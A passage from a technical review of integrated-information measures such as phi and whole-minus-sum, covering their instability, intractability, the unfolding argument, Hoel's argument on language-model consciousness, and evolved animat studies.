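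The decomposition has 4 amounts for two sources, 18 for three and 7,579 for five, and Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation intractable for six or more. Researchers can instead analyse units two at a time and combine the results, but this can completely miss synergy among larger groups. If the output is the parity of three coin flips, no pair of inputs shares any information with it, so every pairwise synergy is zero even though all three inputs together determine the output.

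### Decomposing change over time

Integrated information decomposition applies the same idea to a system's past and present together. At each of the two moments, information can be redundant, unique to A, unique to B or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, or atoms, for two units. Information has moved if it was unique to A and is now unique to B, and it has been stored if it is still unique to A. On the natural reading, the swapping pair has two 1-bit atoms of movement, the separate pair has two 1-bit atoms of storage, and the identical pair has one bit that stays redundant.

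Ordinary mutual information provides only nine equations for these 16 unknowns, one for each pairing of A, B or both at the earlier moment with A, B or both at the later one. As before, a researcher has to supply a redundancy function.

The atoms do explain the strange behaviour of whole-minus-sum. Writing out its terms shows that it adds up nine of the atoms, leaves out six and subtracts one. The subtracted atom is the information that was redundant and stays redundant, which accounts for the −1 of the identical pair. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity*, correct the measure by adding this atom back:

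corrected score = whole-minus-sum + min I(M_i(t−τ) ; M_j(t)),

where the minimum is over every choice of an earlier part i and a later part j. The identical pair now scores 0 instead of −1, and the four-unit system whose score cancelled to zero now scores 1 bit.

The 2021 paper interprets even the corrected score as a combination of information moving between parts, information that several parts modify together, and information stored across more than one part. A high score therefore indicates that at least one of these forms of processing, in the informational sense, is occurring, but not which one.

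The paper's main experiment used 256 oscillators in eight groups, with strong connections within each group and weaker ones between groups. The corrected score was zero when the oscillators were out of step, peaked in a narrow band where groups kept falling in and out of step, and fell again once all the oscillators had synchronised. The oscillators were untrained, like the random reservoirs whose information storage rises near the edge of chaos.

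### Calculating φ step by step

Whole-minus-sum uses the states a system actually visits. φ, the system integrated information of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, is calculated for one particular current state, but it depends on what the system would do from any state. The swapping pair is small enough to work out φ by hand for the state in which A is on and B is off.

1. *Perturb the system.* The researcher sets the system to each of its possible states in turn, holding everything outside it fixed, and records the probability of each next state. The pair has four states, and all of them count equally, however rarely the pair would reach them unaided.

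2. *Find the effect state and the cause state.* For the current state s, each possible next state e gets a score of

 p(e|s) log₂ [ p(e|s) / p(e) ],

 where p(e) is the average probability of e over all starting states. The highest score wins. Here the pair is certain to move to "A off, B on", which has an average probability of 1/4, so the score is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A similar calculation backwards in time finds the cause state, also with 2 bits.

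3. *Try every cut.* A cut divides the units into parts and replaces each part's inputs, its outputs or both with random noise. Its loss on the effect side is

 p(e|s) log₂ [ p(e|s) / p_cut(e|s) ],

 and the smaller of the losses on the cause side and the effect side counts. Cutting the connection from B to A turns A into a coin flip, which halves the probability of the effect state and loses 1 bit. Cutting both connections loses 2 bits.

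4. *Select a cut by its normalised loss.* The researcher divides each loss by the number of connections that the cut could sever, and picks the smallest result. In the swapping pair, 1 bit for one connection ties with 2 bits for two. The theory settles such a tie in favour of the larger loss.

5. *Report the raw loss.* φ is the loss of the selected cut before the division, which is 2 bits here.

φ is zero if any cut loses nothing. This happens whenever the connections give some unit no way to influence another, even indirectly, so feed-forward networks have a φ of zero.

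φ is zero for both the separate pair and the identical pair, because neither has any connections between its units to cut. They differ only in how their starting states came about, and step 1 replaces those with the researcher's own. Whole-minus-sum does distinguish them. Mediano, Seth and Barrett describe this as the difference between measuring a mechanism and measuring its dynamics.

The value of φ also depends on which version of the measure is used. He and colleagues follow the theory's reference software, PyPhi, and cap the result, which the 2022 formula does not do. Part of the cap shrinks as the system's next state becomes more predictable. If each unit in the swapping pair copies correctly 90% of the time, the 2022 formula gives 1.37 bits and the capped version gives 0.30. If the units never make a mistake, the values are 2 bits and 0.

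| System | Bits retained | Total correlation | Whole-minus-sum | Corrected score | φ, 2022 formula | φ with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping pair | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate pair | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identical pair | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two versions of φ disagree as much as possible about the swapping pair. The parity networks of He and colleagues, in which each unit computes whether an odd number of its inputs are on, behave the same way. Their capped φ falls to zero as the units become perfectly reliable. Trained networks usually run without noise, so anyone interpreting a φ of zero needs to know which version was used.

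### Why φ jumps

In step 4 the researcher selects a cut by its loss per connection, but in step 5 the researcher reports its total loss, so a tiny change in the network can produce a large change in φ.

He and colleagues illustrate this with a network of four parity units that each read the other three and are correct about 82% of the time. Cutting the three inputs of one unit loses 0.328 bits, or 0.109 per connection. Cutting all twelve connections loses 1.312 bits, which is also 0.109 per connection. When cuts tie, the one with the larger total loss is selected, and φ after the cap is 1.129 bits. If one unit becomes less reliable by less than one part in ten million, cutting off that unit alone loses very slightly less per connection than any other cut. That cut is then selected, and φ falls to 0.328 bits.

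That example relies on a perfect tie between four equal units, but He and colleagues also prove that a network without any such symmetry can lie next to a jump in φ. In their case, the choice is between a cut through three connections and one through ten. φ is below 0.273 bits on one side of the boundary and above 0.870 on the other. The numbers of connections determine the size of the jump, because when the two cuts have equal loss per connection, the smaller one has 3/10 of the larger one's total loss.

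Such jumps are common. He and colleagues started from every state with φ above zero in their 400 random four-unit networks, 317 of which had at least one such state. From each state, they moved the network's weights and biases in random directions and tracked φ. Over 1,976 such paths they found 849 discontinuities, 99% of which changed φ by between 25% and 100%. In 720 cases, the cut used to calculate φ changed. In the other 129, the selected cause or effect state changed, and in all but one of these φ jumped to or from zero.

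A small change can therefore take φ from zero to a substantial positive value. Training also changes weights in small steps, so a sudden change in φ between two stages of training would not by itself show that the network had reorganised.

The jumps also make φ hard to measure in a network whose exact probabilities are unknown. He and colleagues fitted model networks to as many as 262,144 observed transitions. The models predicted the transitions almost perfectly, yet 1% of the models gave values of φ that were off by more than 20%. Leaving a unit out of the recording makes φ even harder to measure. If a researcher records only three units of the four-unit parity network, one step at a time, the same data can be compatible with values of φ as far apart as 0 and 1.13 bits, depending on the fourth unit.

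The normalisation that causes these jumps is meant to help the search find the natural place to divide a system. If two large groups of units communicate through a narrow bridge, the natural division is at the bridge, but cutting off one peripheral unit might lose less in total, and a search by raw loss would then choose that cut. He and colleagues also find that when φ jumps from 1.129 to 0.328 bits, the full structure of causes and effects, which the theory uses to describe the content of an experience, changes by only 0.02%, and the set of units that the theory identifies as conscious stays the same. A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that the jumps are a much bigger problem for φ as a measurement than for the theory. But they still matter to anyone who wants to test a trained network with φ, because the test relies on that measurement.

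### Six measures on the same networks

The choice between measures would hardly matter if they usually agreed. In 2018, Mediano and colleagues tested whether they do by applying six of them to the same simulated networks. Each unit's next value was a weighted sum of the units' current values plus Gaussian noise. They only considered splits into two equal parts, so that the choice of division wouldn't affect the comparison.

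Besides whole-minus-sum and stochastic interaction, the comparison included four other measures. Integrated synergy is the information about the future that the parts provide only when taken together. Decoder-based integration is the information lost by decoding the past while ignoring correlations between the parts. Geometric integration is the distance to the closest model without connections between the parts. Causal density is the average information transferred between pairs of units, and computing it doesn't involve finding the division of the system with the least integration.

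The first test used two connected units and gradually increased the correlation between their noise, as if a common disturbance were affecting both more and more. The second test ranked six networks of eight units: a fully connected network, two that an algorithm had optimised for a high whole-minus-sum score, a two-way ring, the same ring with two shortcuts, and a one-way ring.

| Measure | Two units, as noise correlation rises | Highest-ranked network of eight units |
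|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | falls below zero | one-way ring |
| Stochastic interaction | rises without limit | optimised, weighted |
| Integrated synergy | falls to zero | one-way ring |
| Decoder-based | falls to zero | one-way ring |
| Geometric | unchanged | one-way ring |
| Causal density | falls to zero | optimised, weighted |

In the first test, the same change to two units makes one measure rise very sharply, leaves another unchanged and reduces the rest to zero or below. The measures agree better when ranking the six networks, and all six measures rank the fully connected network last. But this agreement may not have much to do with integration. Mediano and colleagues also computed the total information that each network carries from one step to the next, without dividing the network into parts, and this control ranks the six networks in the same order as integrated synergy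 and geometric integration.

The rankings also depend on the overall strength of the connections. When this is lowered in every network, the two optimised networks overtake the one-way ring on whole-minus-sum. Under integrated synergy and geometric integration, networks that score higher tend to have lower values on a standard index of structural complexity.

Mediano and colleagues recommend integrated synergy, decoder-based integration and causal density, because these measures fall as shared noise increases and rise as connections strengthen. They call the whole-minus-sum measure erratic. Their criteria come from the idea that a complex system should combine integration with some independence among its parts, and their simulated networks had no task to perform. Their recommendation is therefore little evidence of which measure would best detect useful processing. They didn't include φ in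 the comparison because its first step gives equal weight to every possible state, which is impossible for variables with an unlimited range.

### More than one right answer

A measure should also have only one value for a given system. The main quantity in IIT 3.0, the previous version of the theory, was Φ, which differs from φ and summarises the whole structure of causes and effects. Calculating Φ requires finding, for each group of units, the earlier units whose states the group best reflects. In a system made of an AND gate and an OR gate that feed each other, three candidates can tie for the AND gate: its own past, the OR gate's past and both together. The tied candidates are equally strong but have different probability distributions, which a later step of the calculation depends on.

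Working through all the combinations gives 83 values of Φ for this two-gate system, including zero. The theory's proponents suggested breaking ties by choosing the largest candidate, and others argued for the smallest. Neither rule always works, because tied candidates can be the same size. In those cases the software took the first candidate in its list.

If two cause states, effect states or cuts tie, the rules in version 4.0 choose the one that gives the larger φ. The theory derives this rule from the principle that what exists is whatever exists the most. The rule produces a single number, but a reader who doesn't accept the principle has no other reason to prefer that number. For the network of four equally reliable parity units, the opposite convention would give 0.328 bits instead of 1.129. Exact ties should be rare among trained weights, so the jumps on either side of a tie are probably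 the bigger problem.

### Large networks and real ones

The computation needed for φ grows so fast with system size that exact results come only from tiny systems. The number of states to perturb doubles with each on-off unit, from 16 for four units to about a million for twenty. The number of distinct cuts also grows quickly, from 22 for three units to 150 for four and 1,061 for five in He and colleagues' implementation. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads. Even if each head were a single on-off unit, there would be about 2 × 10⁴³ states to perturb. To identify a system as a whole, the theory also requires comparing φ across overlapping sets of units and across every way of grouping small components into larger ones.

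Measures based on recorded activity avoid the perturbations but still require a search for a division. Eight units can be split into equal halves in 35 ways, and forty units in about 69 billion. The 2018 comparison describes a shortcut in which researchers use network-clustering methods to propose a few likely divisions, then check only those. This makes networks of hundreds of units manageable, but it may miss the division across which integration is weakest.

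In their 2026 assessment, Barrett and colleagues argue that more computing power would not be enough, because the theory's quantities have no definite value for most real systems, including brains. The formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present state. But a physical system can usually be divided into components in some ways that make the next state depend on earlier states too. To cut such a system, a researcher would have to make assumptions about its whole history. Treating all possible histories as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because the result doesn't always converge as the history gets longer.

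Barrett and colleagues call the measures used on brain recordings proxies for Φ rather than approximations, because Φ has no definite value to approximate. Newton's theory of gravity does approximate Einstein's for the path of a rocket, because both theories give definite paths that can be compared.

An artificial network is an easier case in some ways, because it runs in discrete steps and its builders know every connection. But its activations are effectively continuous, and in many common kinds of unit they have no upper limit, so there is no natural way to weight all states equally. A researcher could impose a range or reduce each activation to on or off, but φ would then depend on that choice.

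The problem of history also arises when a researcher measures a language model without its key-value cache, because the activations at one token then don't determine those at the next. Including the cache solves this, but it adds thousands of numbers to the system with every token, and the formula for φ assumes a fixed set of units.

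## Can two networks do the same task with different amounts of integration?

Yes, because φ is positive only if influence runs in both directions between the parts of a network, and networks can do many tasks without that. In a feed-forward network, the first layer receives nothing from the other layers, so cutting its inputs from them changes nothing. φ is therefore zero, however large the network is and however well it performs.

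The whole-minus-sum measure of integration behaves differently. In one chain of three noiseless units, the first is a fresh coin flip at every step and each of the others copies the unit before it. The chain's earlier state gives 2 bits of information about its present state. For any split of the chain in two, the parts separately account for at most 1 of those bits, so whole-minus-sum is at least 1 bit. The same chain has zero φ because φ's cuts can block influence in one direction and leave the other direction alone.

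A network with a φ of zero can also contain groups of units with a positive φ. Suppose signals pass through a feed-forward stage and then through a group of units with loops between them. Cutting the connections into the first stage still makes no difference, so the whole network has a φ of zero. Under the theory, the looped group would then be the candidate for consciousness.

### The unfolding argument

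Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, used the zero for feed-forward networks against integrated information theory, and against any other theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure. Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which researchers ultimately tie to what people report experiencing.
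2. For any recurrent system, there are feed-forward systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with identical inputs and outputs, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

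If a recurrent system reports its experiences exactly as a person does, its feed-forward equivalent gives the same reports. If the theory's supporters accept that the equivalent is conscious, the theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment could support the denial, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science.

For the second premise, they cite theorems showing that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function as closely as desired. He and colleagues prove that unrolling a network of noisy on-off units exactly reproduces the probabilities of its final states. Unrolling n units over T steps takes n(T + 1) units, so a four-unit network that runs for 1,000 steps has a feed-forward equivalent with 4,004 units.

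Doerig and colleagues also give a practical example. Feed-forward networks learned to play Atari video games better than people, and researchers later matched this performance with recurrent networks. The argument requires the two networks to have the same input-output function, but this example shows only that both designs can play well, which they could do without making the same moves.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, since a supporter of the theory could say that measurements of brain activity are a legitimate test. But that dispute is about consciousness, and we need only the second premise to separate φ from processing in the functional sense. If every task of limited length has a feed-forward solution, a φ of zero can't show that a network is unable to do such a task.

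Doerig and colleagues expect φ to accompany useful processing in brains, because a feed-forward network usually needs many more neurons than a recurrent one to do the same task, and space in the skull is limited. On this view, φ could be a reasonable sign of efficient processing where space is tight but a poor one elsewhere.

### An exact pair

The recurrent network and the chain from the first section do exactly the same task, although φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. In the recurrent network, each unit computes the parity of the other three. A researcher sets unit 1 and reads it two steps later.

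Without noise, the output would always equal the input. After two steps, unit 1 holds the parity of the states that units 2, 3 and 4 had after one step. Each of those states is itself a parity that includes unit 1's starting state, so it enters the result three times, while the other units' starting states each enter twice. Two copies of the same state cancel out in a parity, so only unit 1's starting state remains.

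But the units are noisy, and compute their parities correctly with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. If p is the probability that a unit is right, 2p − 1 measures how much better it is than a coin flip, which is 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70 for the four units. The errors are independent and any two cancel, so the value of 2p − 1 for the output is the product of these four numbers, 0.155. The output therefore matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or 0.578.

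The chain copies unit 1 to unit 2 and then to unit 3, and each copy is correct with probability 0.697. Each step has a value of 0.394 on the same scale, so the two steps together again have a value of 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155. The output therefore matches the input with probability 0.578, whatever state the other units start in.

The construction also works with more reliable units, which matters because a network that is right 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, is hardly competent. If every unit in the recurrent network were right 95% of the time, the formula from He and colleagues would give a φ of about 0.30 bits, and the output would match the input 83% of the time. A chain whose units each copied correctly 90.5% of the time would do equally well with a φ of zero.

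The two networks are equivalent only at a delay of two steps. After one step, unit 1 of the recurrent network contains no information about its own starting state, because it reads only the other three units. By then, unit 2 of the chain already holds a copy of the input.

Recording from inside the networks also distinguishes them, because unit 2 copies the input after one step in the chain, while in the recurrent network its state also depends on units 3 and 4. He and colleagues calculate that recording this one unit, with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units takes about four trials. These estimates are for a researcher who already knows both candidates exactly and only has to decide between them, which is much easier than measuring φ in an unknown network.

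He and colleagues conclude that the unfolding argument shows only that we can't tell two implementations apart by their behaviour. Doerig and colleagues could reply that the recording identifies the wiring but doesn't show which wiring is conscious. This reply has less force for questions about processing, because the researcher wants to know how the signal gets from input to output.

### Twins of the same size

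A feed-forward equivalent often needs extra units, so φ might measure how efficiently a network uses its units. Two sets of examples compare networks of the same size.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three versions of an electronic tollbooth that opens after eight valid coins. Each has three on-off units, and therefore eight internal states, and each coin moves it to the next state in the cycle. The versions differ only in which on-off pattern represents which coin count. φ is 2 bits for two of them and zero for the third, in which one unit influences the other two but they don't influence it.

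Binary counting shows how a counter can work without feedback between its units. The lowest digit flips with every coin. The second digit flips when the lowest goes from 1 to 0, and the third flips when the second goes from 1 to 0. Each unit has to store its own digit, but it needs no input from the units for higher digits. A network with a φ of zero can therefore hold a memory indefinitely, as long as each unit keeps its own part of it.

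The two versions with the same φ have Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64, where Φ is the theory's summary of the whole structure of causes and effects. So according to the theory, these two counters differ in how much experience they have, even though they have the same number of units and the same function.

*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) gives a method for finding such twins. A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that behaves like a conscious one but has no experience. The method splits a network's states into two halves so that, at the next step, the states in each half either all stay there or all move to the other half. The twin's first unit records which half the network is in. The method then splits each half in the same way to get the second unit, and so on. Each unit depends only on itself and on earlier units.

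In their simplest example, the first network has an AND gate and an OR gate, each of which takes the states of both gates as input. Its twin has a unit that copies its own state and an OR gate that takes the states of both units as input. In the table, the first digit is the state of the AND gate or the copying unit, and the second is the state of the OR gate.

| AND/OR network | Next state | COPY/OR twin | Next state |
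|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 01 | 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |

The networks do the same thing with two of the labels swapped. Using Φ from version 3.0 of the theory, Hanson and Walker reported a positive value for the first network and zero for the second. In version 4.0, φ is zero for both networks, so the example no longer shows a difference in integration. An AND gate that is off stays off whatever the OR gate does, and an OR gate that is on stays on whatever the AND gate does. In every state the first network can reach, the AND gate is off, the OR gate is on, or both, so one of the two connections can be cut without making a difference.

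Their second example avoids this problem because it uses three parity gates, two of them inverted, and replacing any input of a parity gate with noise makes its output equally likely to be 0 or 1. φ is positive for this network under the 2022 formula. In its twin, one unit alternates, the second keeps its own state and the third copies the second, so φ is zero.

Hanson and Walker acknowledge that not every computation has a twin of the same size. In a feed-forward network of noiseless on-off units, the first unit can only stay constant or alternate, and each further unit can at most double the length of the repeating pattern. The pattern's length must therefore be a power of two. The tollbooth's eight coins meet this condition, but a tollbooth that opened after every six coins indefinitely would need a loop between at least two of its units.

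The Krohn–Rhodes theorem (1965) guarantees a feed-forward version of any finite machine, but that version may need more states overall, and some of its components may need more than two states each. In a six-coin counter, one component could have three states. Building that component from on-off units would reintroduce the loop inside it. Whether the counter is feed-forward therefore depends on what the researcher treats as one unit.

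### Integration without a task

Adding integration to a network can be as easy as removing it. The 4.0 paper describes a ring of six noisy units that has a φ of 1.74 bits. Each unit copies the one before it. Removing one connection would turn the ring into a chain with a φ of zero. According to the paper, making the ring longer would not increase φ.

Doerig and colleagues describe a way to raise integrated information without changing a network's function. An engineer inserts a highly integrated device into a feed-forward network, then adds feed-forward layers that exactly undo the device's effect on the signal. The outputs stay the same, but the network now contains a part with as much integrated information as the engineer likes. The method requires a device whose effect can be undone, and they point to one based on an invertible matrix calculation.

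They took the idea of such devices from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), Aaronson argued that the theory assigns large amounts of consciousness to systems that do nothing intelligent. Much of the later debate concerned flat grids of logic gates, with each gate connected to its nearest neighbours. Barrett and colleagues explain that Φ for such a grid rises without limit as the grid grows, even if all its gates are inactive.

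Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, accepted this conclusion in a 14-page reply. According to Aaronson's summary in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi set aside technical objections to the calculation and agreed that the theory implies simple systems of this kind are conscious. The theory associates a grid's structure with the experience of empty space, so on this view a grid might experience something like what a person does when looking at a blank wall.

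Aaronson objected that the theory's supporters use intuition selectively. He said they count it as a success that the theory gives a low Φ to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that seems to contribute little to consciousness, but tell critics to ignore their intuitions when it gives a high Φ to a grid. Barrett and colleagues partly defend the theory by arguing that a high Φ at one moment isn't enough for a rich conscious life. On their view, an inactive grid would have a single, nearly empty experience that never changed.

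The inactive grid is also the clearest example of integration without activity. Every gate stays constant, so active information storage, transfer entropy and whole-minus-sum are all zero. Φ can still be large because it depends on what the gates would do if somebody set them to other states. Under the theory in *IIT 4.0*, a system that has settled into a fixed state may likewise have an experience while doing nothing.

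### What the theory's defenders mean by zero

The theory separates function from integration by design, so its defenders can accept examples like these. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, deny that feed-forward networks are conscious but don't conclude that such networks fail to compute. On their account, a system with zero integration has no experience of its own, however well it recognises faces or plays chess.

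In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) defend the approach more generally. They regard behaviour, function and brain activity as essential for studying consciousness, but warn against assuming that science should explain only these objective properties. If they are right, a mismatch between φ and behaviour is unsurprising, because the two are different properties.

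Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that this separation undermines the theory. If experience can vary while everything a system reports stays the same, reports of experience aren't trustworthy. But the theory derives its axioms from people's reflections on their own experience, so Herzog and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts the theory must reject the evidence for its axioms.

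This is a serious problem for the theory as an account of consciousness, but resolving it wouldn't make φ a test of computation. Both sides accept that a feed-forward network can do what a recurrent one does, and they disagree about what this implies for experience. Neither position therefore supports the claim that a φ of zero is evidence that a language model isn't really computing.

### Is a transformer feed-forward?

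As with memory, the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. During a single pass over a fixed text, no signal returns to a lower layer, so φ is zero for this network diagram.

Including the key-value cache doesn't change the result if the text comes from outside. If we treat each layer and its cached keys and values as one unit, each unit reads its own past through the cache and receives the output of the layer below, but receives nothing from higher layers. As in Hanson and Walker's twins, the units form a feed-forward sequence apart from this access to their own past, so φ is zero even though the system has a large memory.

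Text generation adds a loop, because the token that the software picks after the last layer enters the first layer on the next pass. If the system includes this step, its last layer influences its first, and the proof that φ is zero no longer applies. φ can still be zero, as it is in the AND/OR network, which also has a loop. The loop also carries little information, because only the chosen token returns to the first layer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is at most about 16 bits per pass.

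The same model can therefore have a loop while it writes an answer but not while it reads a user's question. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) describes transformers as provably feed-forward, with zero integrated information, and cites a single 2025 preprint for this. It treats the conversation as an external memory that the software feeds back into a fixed network. The claim is correct if the system is only the network, but the proof doesn't cover a system that includes its own generated text.

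The theory concerns physical causes, so it applies to the hardware rather than to any of these diagrams. A graphics chip typically uses the same circuits to compute the first layer and then the last, so it has no separate physical first layer for a cut to isolate. The program's one-way structure therefore doesn't prove that φ is zero for the hardware. A recurrent program would not give the hardware a high φ either. Tononi and Koch expect a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain to experience next to nothing, although the simulated brain would be full of loops. If they are right, making a language model recurrent in software would do little to make it conscious.

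### Hoel's substitution argument

Hoel also argues, without relying on φ, that language models aren't conscious. He generalises the unfolding argument, building on work he published with Johannes Kleiner in 2021. In this framework, a theory of consciousness predicts a system's experience from its internal workings. To test the theory, researchers compare the prediction with what they infer about the system's experience from its reports and other behaviour.

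Suppose we replace the system with one that behaves identically but works differently. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the unchanged inference, and Hoel regards the theory as falsified. If the prediction can never change unless the behaviour does, the theory only restates the behaviour, and he calls it trivial.

Hoel applies this to a language model by describing two replacements. A feed-forward network with a single, very wide hidden layer could approximate the model's outputs as closely as one likes, and a lookup table could reproduce that network's outputs. He argues that only a trivial theory could imply that the table is conscious. A theory that implied the language model is conscious and the table isn't would have to rely on some internal difference between them, but because their behaviour is the same, the substitution would falsify the theory. He concludes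 that no falsifiable, non-trivial theory can imply that the model is conscious, and that it therefore isn't.

The last step assumes that a true theory of consciousness exists and that it is falsifiable and non-trivial. Hoel states this assumption and says that without it, he has shown only that no scientifically informative theory could imply that the model is conscious. The argument also assumes that evidence about a model's consciousness can come only from its inputs and outputs. Doerig and colleagues' third and fourth premises make a similar assumption about brains.

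The substitutes need only exist in principle. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every text of just ten tokens would have about 10⁴⁷ entries. Hoel still thinks the replacements could be constructed, because each step uses a known method, and suggests that someone might carry out a version of them for a small enough model.

Hoel appeals to continual learning to avoid ruling out human consciousness as well. People change with every experience, so a fixed table that maps each present input to an output can't replace a person. Hoel also rejects a table that lists a response for every possible life history as a substitute, because it changes what counts as the input. By contrast, he treats a language model's conversation history as part of the input to a system that never changes. His conclusion covers only models whose weights stay fixed in use, and he leaves open whether a model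 might be conscious during training.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that internal evidence doesn't count, and for processing that assumption is clearly wrong. An engineer can test whether a pocket calculator adds by opening it, tracing the circuit that carries a digit from one column to the next, and checking that changing the carry changes the answer. Yet a lookup table could replace the calculator, because it accepts only a limited number of digits, so an argument of the same form would conclude that no testable theory could say that the calculator adds.

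## Do storage and integration rise or fall as a network learns?

If a network needed storage or integration to do its task, we would expect both to rise as it learns. Some studies have found that they rise and others that they fall, partly because a single improvement in a network can raise one measure and lower another.

In the identical pair described earlier, two units hold the same bit, while in the separate pair each unit holds its own. If training turns the identical pair into the separate pair, the two units together retain 2 bits instead of 1. Total correlation falls from 1 bit to 0, whole-minus-sum rises from −1 to 0, and φ stays at 0. Depending on the measure, a researcher could correctly report that integration fell, rose or stayed the same.

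### Agents that evolve in a maze

Much of the evidence for a rise comes from animats, simulated agents with very small networks as brains. These networks improve by evolution, not by correcting errors. Each agent's genome specifies its network. The agents that perform best leave the most copies of their genomes, and random mutations change the copies.

Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, gave each agent 12 on-off units: six sensors, two motors and four internal units. The agent had to cross a maze of parallel walls, each with one door. While it stood in a doorway, one sensor indicated whether the next door was to the right. The agent had to remember this signal because it disappeared as soon as the agent moved on. An agent that didn't use the signal could reach at most 70% of the maximum fitness.

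They ran evolution 64 times, with 300 agents and 50,000 generations in each run, and compared agents from near the end of each run. The rank correlation between fitness and integration was 0.94, where 1 would mean that both ranked the runs identically. Their integration measure comes from a 2008 version of integrated information theory, and they computed it from each agent's activity as it moved. It is in effect the stochastic interaction (whole-minus-sum plus total correlation) across the weakest division of a group of units, using the group that scores highest.

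Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the experiment with 126 new runs of 60,000 generations, and the same comparison gave a correlation of 0.79. They also tracked fitness and integration within each lineage, from the first generation to the last, and found correlations that averaged 0.69 but varied widely. Tononi and Koch later overstated the relationship in these simulations by calling it monotonic, which would mean that more adapted agents always have more integration.

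Joshi and colleagues instead found a minimum level of integration for any given fitness, and this minimum rose with fitness. There was no corresponding maximum, so agents could gain integration without performing any better. As a control, the researchers made reproduction random in evolved populations. Over 1,000 generations, the best agent's fitness fell from 91% to 0.03%, and integration fell from as much as 1.57 bits to 0.12 bits. So selection had been maintaining the integration. But unchecked mutation also damages the links from sensors to motors, which would lower almost any measure of information flow.

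An agent can score above zero on this measure without memory or feedback. A reflex in which a motor copies an unpredictable sensor has a positive score, like the copying chain in the previous section, although its φ is zero.

Any agent that responds to unpredictable signals will have some integration in this sense, so we should expect fitter agents to need more of it. Edlund and colleagues report that the highest-scoring group usually contained only sensors and motors, and occasionally also the memory unit, which fits this explanation. But reflexes can't explain everything, because Edlund and colleagues' integration measure predicted fitness better than the information passing directly from sensors to motors did.

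Edlund and colleagues also describe two of the evolved networks. The better one reached 88% of maximum fitness and navigated with a feed-forward circuit around a single memory unit, which kept its state by taking that state as input. The other reached 74% and used a feedback loop between its memory and its motors.

### Perfect agents with a Φ of zero

In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) used the version of Φ from integrated information theory 3.0, in which a reflex has a Φ of zero. Each agent had two sensors, two motors and at most four hidden units, all noiseless. The agent had to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others as they fell towards it and drifted sideways.

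The agent's sensors had a gap between them, so only blocks at least three units wide could activate both at once. In Task 1, a single reading could therefore distinguish the sizes, but the agent needed two to tell which way a block was moving. In Tasks 2 and 3 it had to remember at least one earlier reading to identify the size, and in Task 4 it had to combine at least three steps. The researchers evolved 50 lineages for each task over 60,000 generations and tested every agent on 128 blocks.

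| Task | Sizes to catch / avoid | Average final fitness | Correlation of Φ with fitness | Lineages ending with a perfect score | Of these, Φ of zero | Best fitness with Φ of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 3 | 94.2% | 0.11 | 13 | 7 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | 94.0% | 0.21 | 22 | 6 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 and 4 / 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0.27 | 0 | – | 96.1% |
| 4 | 3 and 6 / 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0.50 | 0 | – | 89.8% |

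Φ was significantly higher on average in Task 4 than in Task 1, even though the agents performed worse, and it followed fitness more closely in the tasks that required more memory. Yet of the 35 lineages that ended with a perfect score, 13 had a Φ of zero. The agents with zero Φ in Task 1 still had memory, because two hidden units each read their own last state. This doesn't count as integration because a single unit can't be divided.

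Individual lineages have equally mixed histories. One Task 1 lineage became integrated as its fitness rose, then lost its integration around generation 13,800, and its fitness jumped. Another scored 87.5% with a Φ of zero, became integrated at about generation 51,700, and reached a perfect score about 500 generations later. Its average Φ at the end was only 0.10, compared with 1.13 for the best agent in Task 4.

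Albantakis and colleagues also made Task 1 harder by disabling one sensor, so that the agents had to identify a block's size from memory. Average fitness fell to 82.8% and integration rose. The four best lineages all handled 98.4% of the blocks correctly, and three of them had a positive Φ. A later study of animats in groups, *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, similarly found lower integration in the two setups where an agent's fitness didn't depend on interacting with others.

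In agents this small, evolution tends to produce more integration when a task demands more memory. It also regularly produces competent agents with no integration, at least for the easier tasks.

### Is there a minimum for each task?

Joshi and colleagues concluded from their boundary that an agent needs a minimum amount of integration to reach a given fitness. But they observed only agents that evolved with 12 noisy units. Networks that did not evolve in their experiment might reach the same fitness with less integration.

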